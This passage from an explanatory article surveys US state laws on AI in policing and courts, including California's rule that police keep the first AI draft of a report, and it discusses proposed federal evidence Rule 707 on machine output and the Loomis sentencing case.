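| State | Subject | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Police reports | Officers disclose the use of generative AI and certify that they checked the report |
| California | Police reports | The same, and the force must keep the first AI draft |
| Virginia | Bail, sentencing, parole and other decisions | A person must make the decision, and defendants may challenge an AI recommendation as the law allows |
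| Louisiana | Evidence | Lawyers must take reasonable care to verify that evidence is authentic |
| California | Courts' own use of generative AI | Courts that allow it must have a policy on accuracy, confidentiality and discrimination |

California's law on police reports written with AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most useful requirement for due process is that police keep the first draft. If the AI wrote that a suspect "reached for" something and the officer changed it to "grabbed", a defence lawyer with the draft can ask why, whereas from a disclosure alone she would learn only that software was involved.

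Virginia's law resembles the limits in *Loomis* and has the same gap. A judge who agrees with a risk score has still made the decision himself, even if the score persuaded him. Of these measures, only California's rule for its courts deals directly with bias against groups. As in Idaho, states found it easier to require disclosure or human review than proof that a tool is fair.

A committee of federal judges and lawyers has proposed a broader rule on evidence, Rule 707. When a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the same reliability test as for an expert's opinion. Prosecutors could then not avoid questions about software simply by choosing not to call an expert. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee took public comments until 16 February 2026, and under the federal rulemaking process the rule could not take effect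 before December 2027.

Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, even in a state that copied it, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. For that reason, the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not consider his argument that COMPAS could not pass the test for expert evidence.
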